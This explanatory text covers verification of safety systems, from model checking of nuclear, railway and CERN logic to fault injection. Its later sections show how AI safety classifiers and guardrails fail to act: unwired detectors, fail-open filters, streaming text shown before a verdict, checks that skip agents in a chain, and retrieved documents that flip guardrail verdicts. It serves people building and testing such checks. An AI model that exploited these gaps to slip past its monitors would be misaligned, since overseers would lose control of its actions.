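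Plants can also estimate failure rates from operating time. To show with 95% confidence that a device fails less than once per million hours, they need about three million hours of operation without a failure, or 34 devices running for ten years. But if a plant's tests can reveal only half of the dangerous failures, its records will omit most of the other half, and the failure rate it calculates will be little more than half the true rate.

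## What can models, simulation and fault injection show that physical tests cannot?

Even thousands of successful physical trials cover only the conditions the tester thought to create. Engineers can cover far more cases, including dangerous ones, by having a computer check a model, which is a simplified description of how the function behaves. Some methods examine every case in the model, and others simulate a selection. Either way, the result applies to the model, and engineers still have to show that the real equipment matches it.

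### Searching every state of a model

In model checking, an engineer specifies a property that must always hold, and software checks it in every state that a model can reach. A state is one complete set of values for the model's variables, such as its inputs, timers and memories. Starting from the initial state, the software follows every possible input to every state it can lead to. If it reaches a state that breaks the property, it prints the steps that led there, which engineers call a counterexample. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds for the model.

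Antti Pakonen of VTT, Finland's technical research centre, collects real design errors that model checking has found. One entry in Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* (2026) concerns a safety system with several redundant channels. Before testing a channel, an operator turns a switch to inhibit it, which disconnects it from the plant. The channel then sends a signal that prevents staff from inhibiting the others. That signal takes one processing cycle to arrive. With two channels, a simplified version behaves like this:

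| Switches turned in cycle 1 | Switches turned in cycle 2 | Channels inhibited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | None | 1 and 2 (wrong) |

A technician who turns one switch and then the other sees the logic refuse the second request and records a pass. The fault appears only when both requests arrive in the same cycle. If a cycle lasts 50 milliseconds and the technician turns the second switch at a random moment within two seconds of the first, the chance of hitting the same cycle is about 1 in 80, so 30 attempts would miss the fault about two times in three. A model checker includes the simultaneous case automatically because it tries every combination of inputs in every cycle.

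The full model had 118 logic blocks and 2.2 × 10²⁴ reachable states. A computer that listed a billion states a second would need about 70 million years to list them all. Each extra on/off value can double the number of states, a problem known as state-space explosion. Many model checkers avoid listing states one by one by using formulas that each describe a large set of them. For example, "channel 1 is inhibited and channel 2 is not" covers every state with those two values, whatever the others are. Another method, bounded model checking, looks only for failures that occur within a fixed number of steps. It is faster, but it can't rule out a failure that takes more steps.

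### CERN's access doors

CERN has used model checking on the system that protects people from the beam of its Super Proton Synchrotron, which feeds the LHC. In each of the system's 16 access zones, an industrial computer monitors the doors and emergency handles and can stop the beam. All 16 computers run the same program with different settings, which change whenever CERN adds or alters a zone. A physical test covers only one configuration at a time.

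In *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2022) checked parts of this program with PLCverif, a tool developed at CERN. The design document contained 106 formulas for 29 program modules. PLCverif translated the program into a model automatically, but the engineers had to turn the formulas into properties by hand.

One module determines whether the doors and other access equipment are in a safe state. Its inputs and settings have about 5 × 10⁵⁵⁵ possible combinations. PLCverif proved in 41 seconds that the module meets the requirement for all of them.

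In a second module, which controls the change between beam and access modes, the tool found several disagreements between the program and the design document. Fernández and colleagues describe two. In one, the document was wrong because its formula for switching to beam mode left out a variable. In the other, the program left out variables from the condition for releasing an access key. CERN corrected the program before commissioning the system.

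A counterexample shows only that the program does not satisfy the formula, so people who knew the system had to decide which of the two to change. If both had left out the same variable, the check would have passed.

Each proof also covers only a single module, which makes it a very thorough component test. It does not cover the data that the 16 zone computers exchange with a central computer and with 16 others at the access points. PLCverif could not handle some other functions because they had too many inputs and settings. Fernández and colleagues recommend the method as a complement to CERN's laboratory tests.

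### Design errors in Finnish nuclear plants

VTT has checked the logic of Finnish nuclear safety systems since 2008, for both plant operators and the regulator. *Model-checking I&C logics* (Pakonen, 2021) reports that VTT had found 66 confirmed design issues by 2020. The categories below overlap.

| Feature of the design issue | Number out of 66 |
|---|---|
| Equipment could act when it should not | 22 |
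| Events had to coincide to within milliseconds | 20 |
| An operator did something improper or at the wrong time | 18 |
| Several systems interacted | 8 |
| The logic froze permanently | 5 |

In one alarm circuit, an operator who pressed the acknowledge button before the alarm condition arose could stop the alarm from ever sounding, even after releasing the button. In another system, a memory started at zero and took at least ten seconds to correct itself, during which the safety function could not act, however high the measured level was. Neither fault would appear in a test that starts with a settled system and an operator who follows the procedure.

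Pakonen's doctoral thesis, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics* (2025), gives the latest count as over a hundred, including work on railways.

VTT's assessments of the 66 issues' possible effects ranged from a failed periodic test to the loss of a safety function, and many of the scenarios were unlikely. VTT sells this service, so its own enthusiasm is weak evidence. But the plant operator, Fortum, changed the design of a reactor trip system and a power control system because of the findings. The Finnish regulator, STUK, said that model checking finds defects that may be impractical to find in a test field or plant simulator, because testers can try only a limited number of signal and timing combinations.

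The number of errors found cannot show how many remain, because VTT's analysts find only violations of the properties they specify. Until recently, their models also assumed that the hardware never failed. The researchers have since added single hardware failures to models from real projects, with almost no change in computing time.

### Railway interlockings, one step at a time

A railway interlocking prevents signallers from sending two trains onto conflicting routes and from moving the points (the movable rails at a junction) under a train. Most computer-based interlockings on British main lines use a design from the 1980s called Solid State Interlocking. Each interlocking has its own site data, which works much like a program.

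SafeCap, a tool that came out of research at Newcastle University, checks this data by induction instead of searching the reachable states. It first proves that a safety principle holds when the system starts, then proves that each possible update preserves it. Together these results show that the principle holds however long the system runs. One such principle requires the track over a set of points to be clear whenever the interlocking orders the points to move.

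Taylor, Iliasov and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Efficiency & Resilience to Human Error*, explain the advantage. The number of proofs is the number of principles multiplied by the number of updates, so it grows in proportion to the size of the system instead of exploding. Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs*, give figures for three projects, each checked against 55 principles:

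| Project | Routes | Updates | Proofs needed (55 × updates) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 140 | 11,078 | 609,290 | 37 seconds |
| Y | 64 | 4,462 | 245,410 | 3 seconds |
| Z | 190 | 112,560 | 6,190,800 | 265 seconds |

An interlocking of this kind has around 2²⁰⁰⁰ potential states.

By 2022 engineers had used SafeCap on 26 British interlockings, six in trials and 20 in live projects. In the trials it consistently found the known errors, including some that the researchers had planted, in minutes of computing time, while manual checking would take weeks. The whole process, including set-up and a commentary on the results, takes a couple of days, according to *SafeCap*, an account by SYSTRA, which helped develop the tool.

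The violations that SafeCap reported were of four kinds:

- errors that engineers had to correct;
- vulnerabilities, where another rule currently prevents the dangerous situation but a later change elsewhere in the data could allow it;
- deliberate exceptions, such as letting one train couple to another;
- false alarms.

Many false alarms come from induction. Suppose a route crosses several sections of track, and the interlocking always releases them in order. To save processing power, the site data requires only that the last section is free before the points move, since the earlier ones must then be free too. SafeCap's proof of a safety principle covers every state in which that principle holds, including states the interlocking can never reach. SafeCap may therefore report a violation for a state in which the last section is free but an earlier one is still locked. Engineers remove the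 false alarm by adding the order of release as another property and proving it too.

The prover also sometimes fails to prove a true statement. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2019 that customised proof rules had eliminated every false alarm seen so far. After more projects, Iliasov and colleagues put the failure rate at less than 1 in 10,000 provable statements. For a project the size of X, that could still leave up to about 60 false alarms for a signalling engineer to review. They do not say how many of the reported violations fell into each of the four groups, so it is hard to judge how much of the reviewers' time is spent on real errors.

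SafeCap's results depend on the assumptions that the trackside equipment matches the plan, that the inputs and outputs are wired to the functions the data gives them, and that points shown as moving together really do so. Nobody had tested these kinds of connection at Fermi 2. Taylor and colleagues mention the 1988 collision at Clapham in London, where a wiring fault let one train run at high speed into the back of another. A proof about an interlocking's data would not detect such a fault.

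For now, railways use SafeCap in addition to manual checks and tests. Its developers want it to replace some of these, and accept that they must first show it will not miss a serious error.

### Joining proofs about separate parts

When a system is too large to check whole, engineers can divide it up. Haxthausen, Fantechi and Gori, in *Decomposing the Verification of Interlocking Systems*, take this approach to large railway networks. The division is only useful if the results for the parts add up to a result for the whole. The assume-guarantee rule gives the condition for that:

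```
Part 1 guarantees A.
Part 2 guarantees P whenever A holds.
-------------------------------------
Parts 1 and 2 together guarantee P.
```

Take a small tank that overflows 30 seconds after fuel reaches the trip height. Each part of its trip has a time limit:

```
Sensor:  if fuel reaches the trip height, the signal changes within 4 s.
Logic:   if the signal changes, the close command follows within 1 s.
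Valve:   if the close command arrives, flow stops within 20 s.
```

Applying the rule to the sensor and the logic shows that the close command arrives within 5 seconds of the fuel reaching the trip height. Applying it again to include the valve shows that flow stops within 25 seconds, which is 5 seconds less than the 30 allowed. The engineer can test or prove each limit separately. If the plant later fits a valve that needs 22 seconds, only the valve's limit changes, and the new total of 27 seconds is still within the 30 allowed.

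Now suppose the valve's data sheet says that it closes within 20 seconds "with an air supply of at least 5 bar". As described earlier, low air pressure weakens the spring that closes this type of valve. The valve's guarantee now depends on both a close command and enough air. The logic unit guarantees the command, but no part guarantees the air supply, so the proof fails at this step.

If the air pressure drops to 3.5 bar, the valve might take 28 seconds to close. Flow would then stop after 33 seconds, 3 seconds too late, even though all three parts had met their written limits. The plant could add a pressure switch that closes the valve when the air supply falls to 5.5 bar, while the spring is still strong enough. The switch would then be a fourth part with its own guarantee. The cable between the logic unit and the valve needs a guarantee too, since the valve's time limit starts when the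 command arrives.

The rule also fails if the reasoning is circular. Suppose the operators pay little attention to the high-level alarm because they expect the trip to work, while the maintenance staff postpone work on the trip because they expect the operators to stop the flow. Each group's reasoning would be sound if the other did its part, but that can be true even when neither does.

Pakonen's collection includes a real mismatch between two blocks. The first produced a pulse lasting exactly five seconds. The second was a timer that ignored any signal of five seconds or less, so the pulse never affected the rest of the logic. Each block did what its designer intended, but the combination failed, much as one would expect from Weyuker's axioms.

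Checking in parts has also found errors in practice. Pakonen's thesis reports design issues in logic that VTT had considered too complex to check. In one project, an issue found while checking parts of a system led him to suspect that another output might oscillate. He used bounded model checking to test for this on a model with 2.6 × 10⁶¹ reachable states. If an operator kept pressing the button after a limit had been reached, the command to close switched on and off repeatedly.

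### A real controller in a simulated plant

Hardware-in-the-loop simulation connects real equipment, usually the controller, to a computer that imitates the rest of the plant in real time. For the fuel tank, the computer calculates the level and sends the real logic unit the current that a transmitter would produce. When the unit commands the valve to close, the computer reduces the simulated flow and recalculates the level. A bench test with a current source and a lamp can show that the logic unit sends the command, but the simulation also shows whether it does so in time. A tester can overfill the simulated tank 50 times a day with a slow valve, a stuck valve or a sudden rise in flow.

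Simulated parts can only behave as their programmers expect the real ones to. In the earlier example of a transmitter with the wrong range, the simulated tank overflows if the simulation imitates the device the plant bought. But the trip works in the simulation if the programmers made the same mistake about the range. Ariane 5's simulated flights had this weakness because software replaced the inertial units that contained the fault.

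A simulator can also supply the tests. The trade news site Rail Business Daily describes developers who built an automatic testing tool on a railway simulator that could already set an interlocking's inputs and read its outputs. The tool took its list of routes from the simulator's track layout. This saves a lot of work, but the tool will not test any route missing from that layout.

Running tests in real time also limits how many cases a tester can try. In VTT's results, 20 of the 66 design issues depended on timing to within milliseconds, which gives some idea of how much this limit matters.

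### Choosing combinations of conditions

When nobody can test every combination, a tester can at least cover every pair. Suppose three conditions might affect the tank's trip, each of them present or absent. In each of these four tests, the tester raises the level and checks that the valve closes:

| Test | One sensor bypassed | Backup processor running | Reset button held down |
|---|---|---|---|
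| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

For any two columns, the four rows contain all four combinations of yes and no. The tests should therefore reveal any fault that depends on only one or two of these conditions. With ten conditions, six well-chosen tests cover every pair, while testing every combination would take 1,024. But a trip that fails only when all three conditions in the table are present would pass all four tests.

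Some of the faults in Pakonen's collection require more than two conditions. One system could order equipment to start and stop at the same time, but only if two measurements were low while two others were high. The order of events can also matter. In one case, a railway controller went offline, a worker moved a set of points by hand, and the controller restarted during conflicting requests. After the conflict ended, the controller locked the points in the wrong position.

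A model checker can generate tests. In *Supporting structure-based test design using model checking*, Lahtinen set coverage rules for logic diagrams, with particular attention to timing, and used a model checker to find inputs that satisfied them. He evaluated the tests with mutation analysis, which makes small deliberate changes to the logic and counts how many the tests detect. On average, the tests detected 90 to 95% of the changes. This result is useful for errors in logic that has been written, but small changes to a diagram do not reproduce the error of leaving out a whole function.

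### Injecting faults and working backwards

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault and watching what the rest of the system does. In a simulation, this costs little and damages no equipment. *Verification of Component Fault Trees using Error Effect Simulations* (Reiter, Zeller and colleagues, 2021) used simulated fault injection to check a fault tree, a diagram that shows which component failures can cause which system failures. The fault tree was for a driver-assistance system that reads speed-limit signs through a camera and suggests when to coast or brake to save energy.

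According to the fault tree, corrupted camera pixels could make the system give wrong advice. Reiter and colleagues blacked out a horizontal strip of the simulated image. The system still read the sign correctly, but at 29.1 seconds into the run instead of 28.8, because the strip hid the sign until the car came closer. The engineers who drew the fault tree had not considered a late reading, so the researchers added it to the tree. They thought corrupted pixels would seldom cause a wrong reading, because the software would most likely recognise no sign at all.

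Reiter and colleagues acknowledge that simulated fault injection cannot guarantee that every relevant fault has been tried. Testers can reduce this problem by injecting the effect of a fault instead of its cause. A simulation in which the tank's high-level switch never responds covers a broken wire, a seized float and the fallen lever at Buncefield, even if nobody has thought of the lever. But the real cause may have other effects that the simulation omits. When Boeing simulated the movement of the 737 MAX's stabilizer this way, it left out the alerts that came with a faulty sensor.

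Engineers can also start from the dangerous outcome and work back to the faults that could cause it. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (Jahanian, Parker and colleagues, 2020) applies an automated version of this method to a power plant's safety program with more than 2,170 logic blocks. One of the program's functions shuts off the gas to a boiler when the water level is too low. Three transmitters measure the level, and any two can trigger the shutoff. Because water's density changes with pressure, the program uses a pressure reading to correct all three level readings.

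The analysis found nine combinations of input failures that would stop the trip from working. Three of them involve two level transmitters reading too high, each with a probability of about 1 in 5 million. Three others involve only one failure, with a probability of about 1 in 2,300, in which the main pressure transmitter reads too high without any sign of a fault. A single pressure transmitter can therefore stop the trip from working despite the three level transmitters, which is easy to overlook in a program of that size.

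Jahanian and colleagues give a total failure probability of 0.0013 for the inputs. That total includes the pressure transmitter's failure three times, once for each pair of working level transmitters. Counting it once gives about 0.00044. The method also assumes the program is correct, so it finds dangerous instrument failures but not the kind of design error VTT looks for.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

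Whichever method engineers use, they need to know what counts as a failure. Jahanian (2025) points out in *What was Said, What was not Said* that a requirement missing from the specification will also be missing from the design, and nobody will look for it during verification or validation. In his experience, process industry specifications usually list what a system must do but seldom what it must not do. An example of such a prohibition is that no reset command may energise the trip relay while a pump is in emergency shutdown.

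A physical test can show that a valve closes when it should, but no finite series of tests can show that it never closes at any other time. A model checker can prove this for a model of the system. Analysts at VTT found 22 cases of unwanted action when they wrote and checked requirements of this kind.

Jahanian recommends exploring the program even where no requirement exists, either by working backwards from its outputs or with software that generates test cases and records the responses. Both have helped him find failures that specifications did not cover. But they usually require custom tools, and someone still has to recognise when an unexpected response is dangerous.

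### Which perception errors matter?

The requirement is especially hard to write for a component that has learned its task from examples. Nobody can list the exact patterns of pixels that show a car, so engineers cannot prove that an image classifier identifies them all correctly. But they can state that the whole vehicle must avoid hitting the car.

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia used this idea in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017), an early study of automatic emergency braking. They first simulated the braking system with two imaginary classifiers, one always right and one always wrong. Comparing the results shows in which situations the outcome depends on the classifier. In the illustration below, a car brakes at 8 m/s² and its camera can first see a stationary car when it is 60 m ahead.

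| Situation | Classifier always right | Classifier always wrong | Search for classifier errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead is pulling away | No collision | No collision | No, an error does no harm |
| Car ahead is stationary, own speed 30 m/s | Stops after 56 m | Collision | Yes |
| Car ahead is stationary, own speed 35 m/s | Collision, needs 77 m | Collision | No, the system needs longer range or better brakes |

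The researchers then searched for images that the real classifier got wrong in situations like the one in the second row, and reran the complete simulation to see whether those errors caused a collision. Testing the classifier alone on thousands of pictures would give an error rate, but most of those errors might not affect safety.

The effect of an error also depends on how long it lasts. At 30 m/s, the car in the table has less than 4 m to spare. A delay of 0.3 seconds, like the one Reiter and colleagues measured, uses up 9 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. At 20 m/s it needs only 25 m to stop, so a delay of more than 1.5 seconds could still leave it room to stop.

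This kind of search can find failures but cannot prove that none remain, because it tries only some of the possible images. Simulated images may also differ from real ones in ways that affect the classifier. The two imaginary classifiers are a convenient starting point, but they don't always represent the best and worst cases. For example, a classifier that repeatedly detects and loses the car ahead could make the brakes engage and release, which may be more dangerous for the traffic behind than never braking.

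## Where does a safety classifier lose its connection to the action inside an AI product?

A safety classifier's finding has no effect unless other software acts on it, and other software also decides what the classifier receives. Suppliers often provide much of this system as a guardrail, a packaged check that can include the classifier, the policy and the enforcement step. Developers still have to connect the guardrail to every point in the product where something could go wrong.

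### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's AI assistant, which can cancel orders, to cancel order 123. The product first searches the shop's documents for the cancellation rules and adds them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval. One AI agent reads the message and the rules, then hands the case to a second agent, which calls a tool, a function that cancels the order in the shop's database. A third agent writes the reply, which appears on the customer's screen a few words at a time.

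| Step | What a classifier could receive | When it could run | What has to act on its finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | The message | Before the first agent starts, or alongside it | The software that starts the agent |
| Retrieved rules | The documents, alone or joined to the message | Before the agent reads them | The software that builds the model's input |
| Handover | The first agent's notes | Before the second agent starts | The software that passes on the case |
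| Tool call | The tool's name and the order number | Before the tool runs | The software that runs tools, or a person who approves the call |
| Tool result | The text that the tool returns | After the cancellation | The software that returns the text to the agent |
| Reply | The reply, whole or in pieces | Before the customer sees it, or while it appears | The software that sends text to the screen |

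Every row needs its own connections, and a check on one row does not cover the others. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, a software library for adding such checks, has five types of "rail" for different points in a conversation. An input rail, for instance, can reject or alter the user's message. NVIDIA also supplies a check that searches text for forbidden patterns, such as credit card numbers. Developers set its patterns separately for user input, model output and retrieved documents.

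If something harmful gets through, three questions usually locate the fault:

| Did the classifier receive the content? | Did it flag the content? | Did the product stop the action? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Broken connection before the classifier |
| Yes | No | No | Classifier error |
| Yes | Yes | No | Broken connection after the classifier |

All three faults look the same to the customer. A more accurate classifier would fix only the classifier error.

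### Eighteen connections that developers repaired

*Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) documents 18 broken connections across 11 groups of projects. All were in frameworks, the reusable software on which developers build AI products. Liao took repairs that developers had already published and tested the versions from just before and after each one with the same harmless marker, called a canary. A case counted only if the older version kept running but missed the marker or failed to act on it, while the repaired version caught it and acted on it.

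In 14 of the 18 cases, the fault reached an enforcement boundary, a point where the software should have blocked, stopped or changed something. In five of these, the software let through content that the repaired version blocked, filtered or rewrote. In three, it continued past a point where it should have paused or sent the case to a person. In the other six, a safety hook, limit or updated rule did not take effect. The evidence is more direct for some cases than for others. Seven of the faults changed an action built into the framework, six involved enforcement that someone had configured, and one showed its effect only through a stand-in component.

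Liao sorts the cases into four families according to the first link that failed.

| Family | Assumption that failed | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The evidence is attached to the object that the monitor reads | 5 |
| Adapter | A positive finding leads to an action | 5 |
| Authority | The monitor reads the version of an event that counts | 4 |
| Surface | The monitor sees every type of request or output | 4 |

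Invariant checks an agent's actions against written policies. In one case, its analyser correctly matched a forbidden tool call nested inside a message, but the label marking the action as pending was attached to the message and not to the call. The software therefore treated the violation as not pending and discarded it.

NeMo Guardrails supplies the adapter example. Its pattern detector found forbidden text and returned a record containing `is_match = true`, but the framework let the text through. The detector's developers had not supplied a mapping, the short function that translates a result into "block" or "allow". NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping* gives the fallback rule for such cases, which explains the outcome:

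```
Is the result true or false?   True → allow, False → block
Is the result a number?        0.5 or more → allow, below 0.5 → block
Is it anything else?           Allow
```

The detector returned a record with several fields, so the last line applied. The repair added the missing mapping. NVIDIA documents this mapping as a function that blocks whenever the detector finds a match.

The other two lines of the fallback rule could also mislead a developer, because they treat "true" and high numbers as safe. If a detector returned a plain "true" to mean "forbidden text found", the rule would allow the text. It would also allow the destructive command from the earlier example, which the coding agent's classifier scored at 0.93. NVIDIA has since removed these defaults. Under NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes*, checks listed in a rail's manifest must return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform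 the content. A developer can still return the wrong decision, but the framework no longer infers a decision from a number or a record.

In the authority family, the software holds two descriptions of the same event and the monitor reads the wrong one. In one of Liao's examples, a framework replaced an agent's public identity with the identity of an internal copy used to run it. If a rule restricts the "refunds" agent but the framework gives the monitor the copy's name instead, the rule may not apply, even though the name is valid and the rule is correct.

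Surface faults appear when a framework accepts a new type of input or output, such as images, that the existing monitor does not read. LiteLLM, which passes requests to many AI models, repaired one such fault. Its text guardrails worked on one request format but not on OpenAI's newer Responses format, which arranges the text differently. According to LiteLLM's release notes for the later patch, the guardrails had been "scanning an empty payload".

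The release notes list eight affected guardrails, all of which relied on the same code to extract text from requests. A company that ran two of them for extra safety would have lost the protection of both on that format. The classifiers themselves had not changed. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, argue from their experience with financial applications that a change to the surrounding software should trigger targeted retests, as a new model would.

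Ordinary tests can easily miss these faults because the rest of the product keeps working. Liao compared different types of test on five of the cases, and the normal functional tests passed in all five. For NeMo and another framework, Haystack, checking that the monitor had seen the marker was not enough either, because the fault came after detection.

### What the 18 cases cannot show

Liao selected cases that could be reproduced reliably, so the counts do not measure how common these faults are or which family is most frequent. The cases also came from published repairs, which leaves out faults that nobody has noticed. Two smaller searches suggest roughly how rare such repairs are among ordinary code changes. A random batch of 55 accepted changes contained no confirmed case. A later search of 300 recently closed proposals, 186 of them accepted, found one confirmed case and three that Liao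 was still trying to reproduce. These figures are weak evidence of how many products have a broken connection today, because one fault in a popular framework can affect many products.

None of the 18 cases shows a connection working, then failing, then being repaired. Liao shows that the version before the repair failed, but does not establish that an update broke a connection that had once worked. Some of the faults may have been there from the start, like a tank's cable wired to the wrong valve at installation.

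Whether something counts as a fault is also partly a matter of judgement. In nine cases, the framework already had a check meant to cover the affected path, and all nine reached an enforcement boundary. In eight, developers had extended the framework but had not yet connected the existing policy to the new part. Liao kept the remaining case separate. Liao's evidence of what each check was meant to cover came mainly from existing tests in eight cases and developers' discussions in five. In the other five, it came from the configuration, the documentation or the way the framework handled an equivalent input.

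The study tested frameworks rather than finished products. A company using the faulty version of NeMo Guardrails might have had another check that caught the same text, or might never have turned on the pattern detector.

### Checks that run on only part of the path

A connection can also be missing by design, and suppliers often document this. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building products from several agents, runs input guardrails only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*.

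Suppose the shop's developer attaches an input guardrail to the second agent, which cancels orders, and tests that agent alone. The agent is first in the test, so the guardrail runs and blocks the bad request. In the product, the agent comes second, so the guardrail never runs. An output guardrail on the third agent does run, but only after the second agent has cancelled the order.

OpenAI recommends placing the check next to the tool that has the side effect. A tool guardrail runs every time an agent calls the tool it is attached to and, according to OpenAI's developer guide, can check the call before and after the tool runs. A developer can also require a person's approval for a tool, which pauses the run even when the call comes from an agent deep in the workflow.

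The approval step still needs a person to make the decision. OpenAI's sample code for cancelling an order prints a line saying that approval is required, then immediately approves the cancellation. This is reasonable in a demonstration, but if a developer copied the code unchanged into the shop's assistant, every request would be approved without a person reviewing it.

Guards attached to tools can also miss actions. The security company Arcjet sells one for OpenAI's toolkit, and its *How do I secure an OpenAI Agents SDK agent?* lists several actions that the guard does not check, including the use of tools hosted by the model's provider, handovers between agents, and commands that an agent runs directly on a computer. The database deletion in the earlier coding example could be one of those commands.

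A classifier may also run at the right moment but lack some of the information it needs. LiteLLM sends its guardrails the definitions of the available tools when they check a request, but not when they check the response. A response check that compares the model's tool call with a list of permitted tools would have to get that list some other way.

Microsoft's content filter for AI models also depends on the product around it. According to Microsoft, the filter can detect hostile instructions hidden in retrieved documents only if the product marks where each document begins and ends. The filter also has an "annotate only" setting, available to approved customers, which labels harmful content but does not block it. Enforcement then depends entirely on the customer's own software, even if the classifier works perfectly. A team might use this setting to try out a new policy without disrupting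 users. If they forgot to turn blocking on afterwards, the labels would look the same as they did during the trial.

Users sometimes discover that a check does not cover one route through a product. In *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, Klymok (2025) reported setting a Microsoft filter to block harmful content on a model, then trying every category through an agent without triggering it. A moderator on Microsoft's support forum replied that the filter worked in a direct test of the model but might not be enforced on the agent route. Although this is a forum answer about an older version of the product, not an official finding, it is a good reason to test a filter through the agent that customers will use.

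### Text that appears before the verdict

Checking a model's reply takes time, and users like to see text appear quickly. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two ways to handle this. By default, the service checks each piece of the reply and sends it only if it passes. In the asynchronous mode, the service sends each word as soon as the model produces it and runs the check in parallel. If the check finds a problem, Microsoft guarantees a warning only within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

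At six characters a word, including spaces, 1,000 characters is about 170 words, so a short answer could appear in full before the warning. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The service sends the words one at a time until a verdict arrives for characters 65 to 1,056. It then ends the stream because the text is protected by copyright, but the user has already received the text sent so far.

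The asynchronous mode leaves part of the enforcement to the customer's product. Microsoft's service can stop the stream, but only the shop's own software can remove the text from the screen, and Microsoft advises customers to build in that removal. The user may still have read or copied the text before it disappears. Microsoft suggests the asynchronous mode for uses like internal development tools and recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

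A product can check a request while the model prepares its answer, and hold the answer until the check finishes. Fiddler, which sells a guardrail that works with LiteLLM, offers a mode that does this. The customer waits for whichever takes longer, the check or the answer. The check cannot remove anything from the request, because the model already has it.

Holding back the answer is enough only if nothing else the agent does could cause harm. OpenAI's toolkit also lets an input guardrail run alongside the agent or finish before the agent starts, and OpenAI recommends the second option when starting the agent is too costly or risky. If the shop's agent could cancel an order within half a second and the guardrail took one second, a guardrail running alongside the agent might report the problem only after the order was canceled.

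### What happens when the filter is unavailable

The fuel tank's inlet valve closes when it loses power. An AI product's developers similarly need to decide what happens to a request when the classifier crashes, takes too long or returns an unreadable answer. The safeguard can fail open, which lets the request continue without the check, or fail closed, which stops the request.

Microsoft's content filter fails open. When the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The service returns the reply with the usual success code, 200, and the usual marker for a finished answer. The only sign of the problem is an error in the `content_filter_results` field, and Microsoft advises developers to check for this error.

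The shop's software could easily miss that error, because everything needed to display the reply is in other fields. Another page in Microsoft's documentation gives the field's name without the final "s". Software that looked only for the wrong name would find no error and treat an unchecked reply as checked.

Suppliers differ on whether a call is allowed or blocked when the safety check fails, and one product can do both. When a developer calls Arcjet's check directly, it fails open, and Arcjet warns that "An ALLOW isn't proof the rules ran." The developer has to query separately whether the check failed. Arcjet's guard for tools denies the call by default if the check fails. OpenAI's separate guardrails library has a setting that reports an error when a guardrail fails to run, distinct from a finding that the content is unsafe.

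The case for failing open is strongest when harmful requests are rare and each one does limited damage. Suppose the shop's assistant receives a million messages a day, 100 of them harmful. Suppose also that the classifier normally catches 95 of those 100, but is unavailable for one message in a thousand.

| Policy | Legitimate messages refused because of outages | Extra harmful messages let through because of outages |
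|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 0 a day | About 1 every 10 or 11 days |
| Fail closed | About 1,000 a day | 0 |

The classifier misses five harmful messages a day even when it is working, so failing open adds about 2% to the total missed. Failing closed would prevent that increase but turn away about 10,000 legitimate messages for each harmful one. Refusing can also be dangerous. If the filter went down in a support service for people in distress, stopping every conversation could leave someone without help.

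The case for failing closed depends on how bad the worst single outcome could be. An unchecked reply about delivery times rarely matters, but a deleted customer database may be impossible to restore, and a delay of a few minutes does little harm by comparison. OpenAI advises developers of authorised cybersecurity agents to fail closed if the review of a sensitive action times out or is unavailable. The calculation above also assumes that outages are unrelated to what people send. If someone is waiting for the filter to go down, far more than one message in ten thousand could be harmful during an outage.

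A product can use different policies for different rows of the request path. The shop could let the assistant keep answering questions during an outage while refusing all cancellations and refunds. Whichever policy it chooses, it should count unchecked requests, because otherwise a filter that fails open can be down for weeks without customers or staff noticing.

### When retrieved documents change the verdict

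In the faults described so far, the classifier never receives the content, classifies it too late to prevent harm, or produces a finding that nothing acts on. A product can also cause a classifier error by sending other text along with the content, even when the content arrives on time.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding retrieved documents changes a guardrail's verdict. The team collected 6,795 harmful requests from seven existing test sets and gave each to five guardrails twice, once alone and once with five related Wikipedia passages. The passages were harmless, so the verdict on the request should have stayed the same. The researchers called each change of verdict a flip. Counting flips does not require knowing which verdict was right, but here they did know, because every request was harmful.

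The study also tested the guardrails on replies. Eight language models produced 54,179 replies to the requests that had documents attached. Each guardrail judged every reply twice, seeing the request once with the documents and once without them.

| What the guardrail judged | Verdicts that changed, on average | Range across the five guardrails | Changes from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10.9% | 3–24% | 72% |
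| Replies | 8.4% | 5–15% | 64% of a sample of 150 |

Llama Guard 4, one of a series of classifiers from Meta, was the least stable on requests, changing its verdict on 24% of them when documents were attached. It missed roughly 1,450 harmful requests that it had flagged when they arrived alone, and caught about 170 that it had previously missed. However, it was the most stable of the three Llama Guard models on replies, so a classifier's stability on requests is a poor guide to its stability on replies.

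The 64% for replies is less certain because the researchers had to judge those changes by hand. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be between about 56% and 72%.

The documents seem to push the guardrails towards a verdict of "safe". When She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless requests, the guardrails changed their verdict on about 14% of them. In two-thirds of those changes, a guardrail accepted a request it had wrongly flagged before an encyclopedia article was added. The added documents therefore reduce false alarms for ordinary users but also make the guardrail less protective.

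Adding a single document caused most of the flips, and increasing the number to ten caused few more. Replacing the relevant passages with random ones reduced the flips for some guardrails and increased them for others. Using a different search method lowered the flip rates, but many flips remained.

The study by She and colleagues covers only five guardrails, two of which are general-purpose models that the researchers instructed to act as classifiers. All the documents came from Wikipedia, so a shop's cancellation rules might have a larger or smaller effect. The researchers acknowledge that other guardrails may be more robust.

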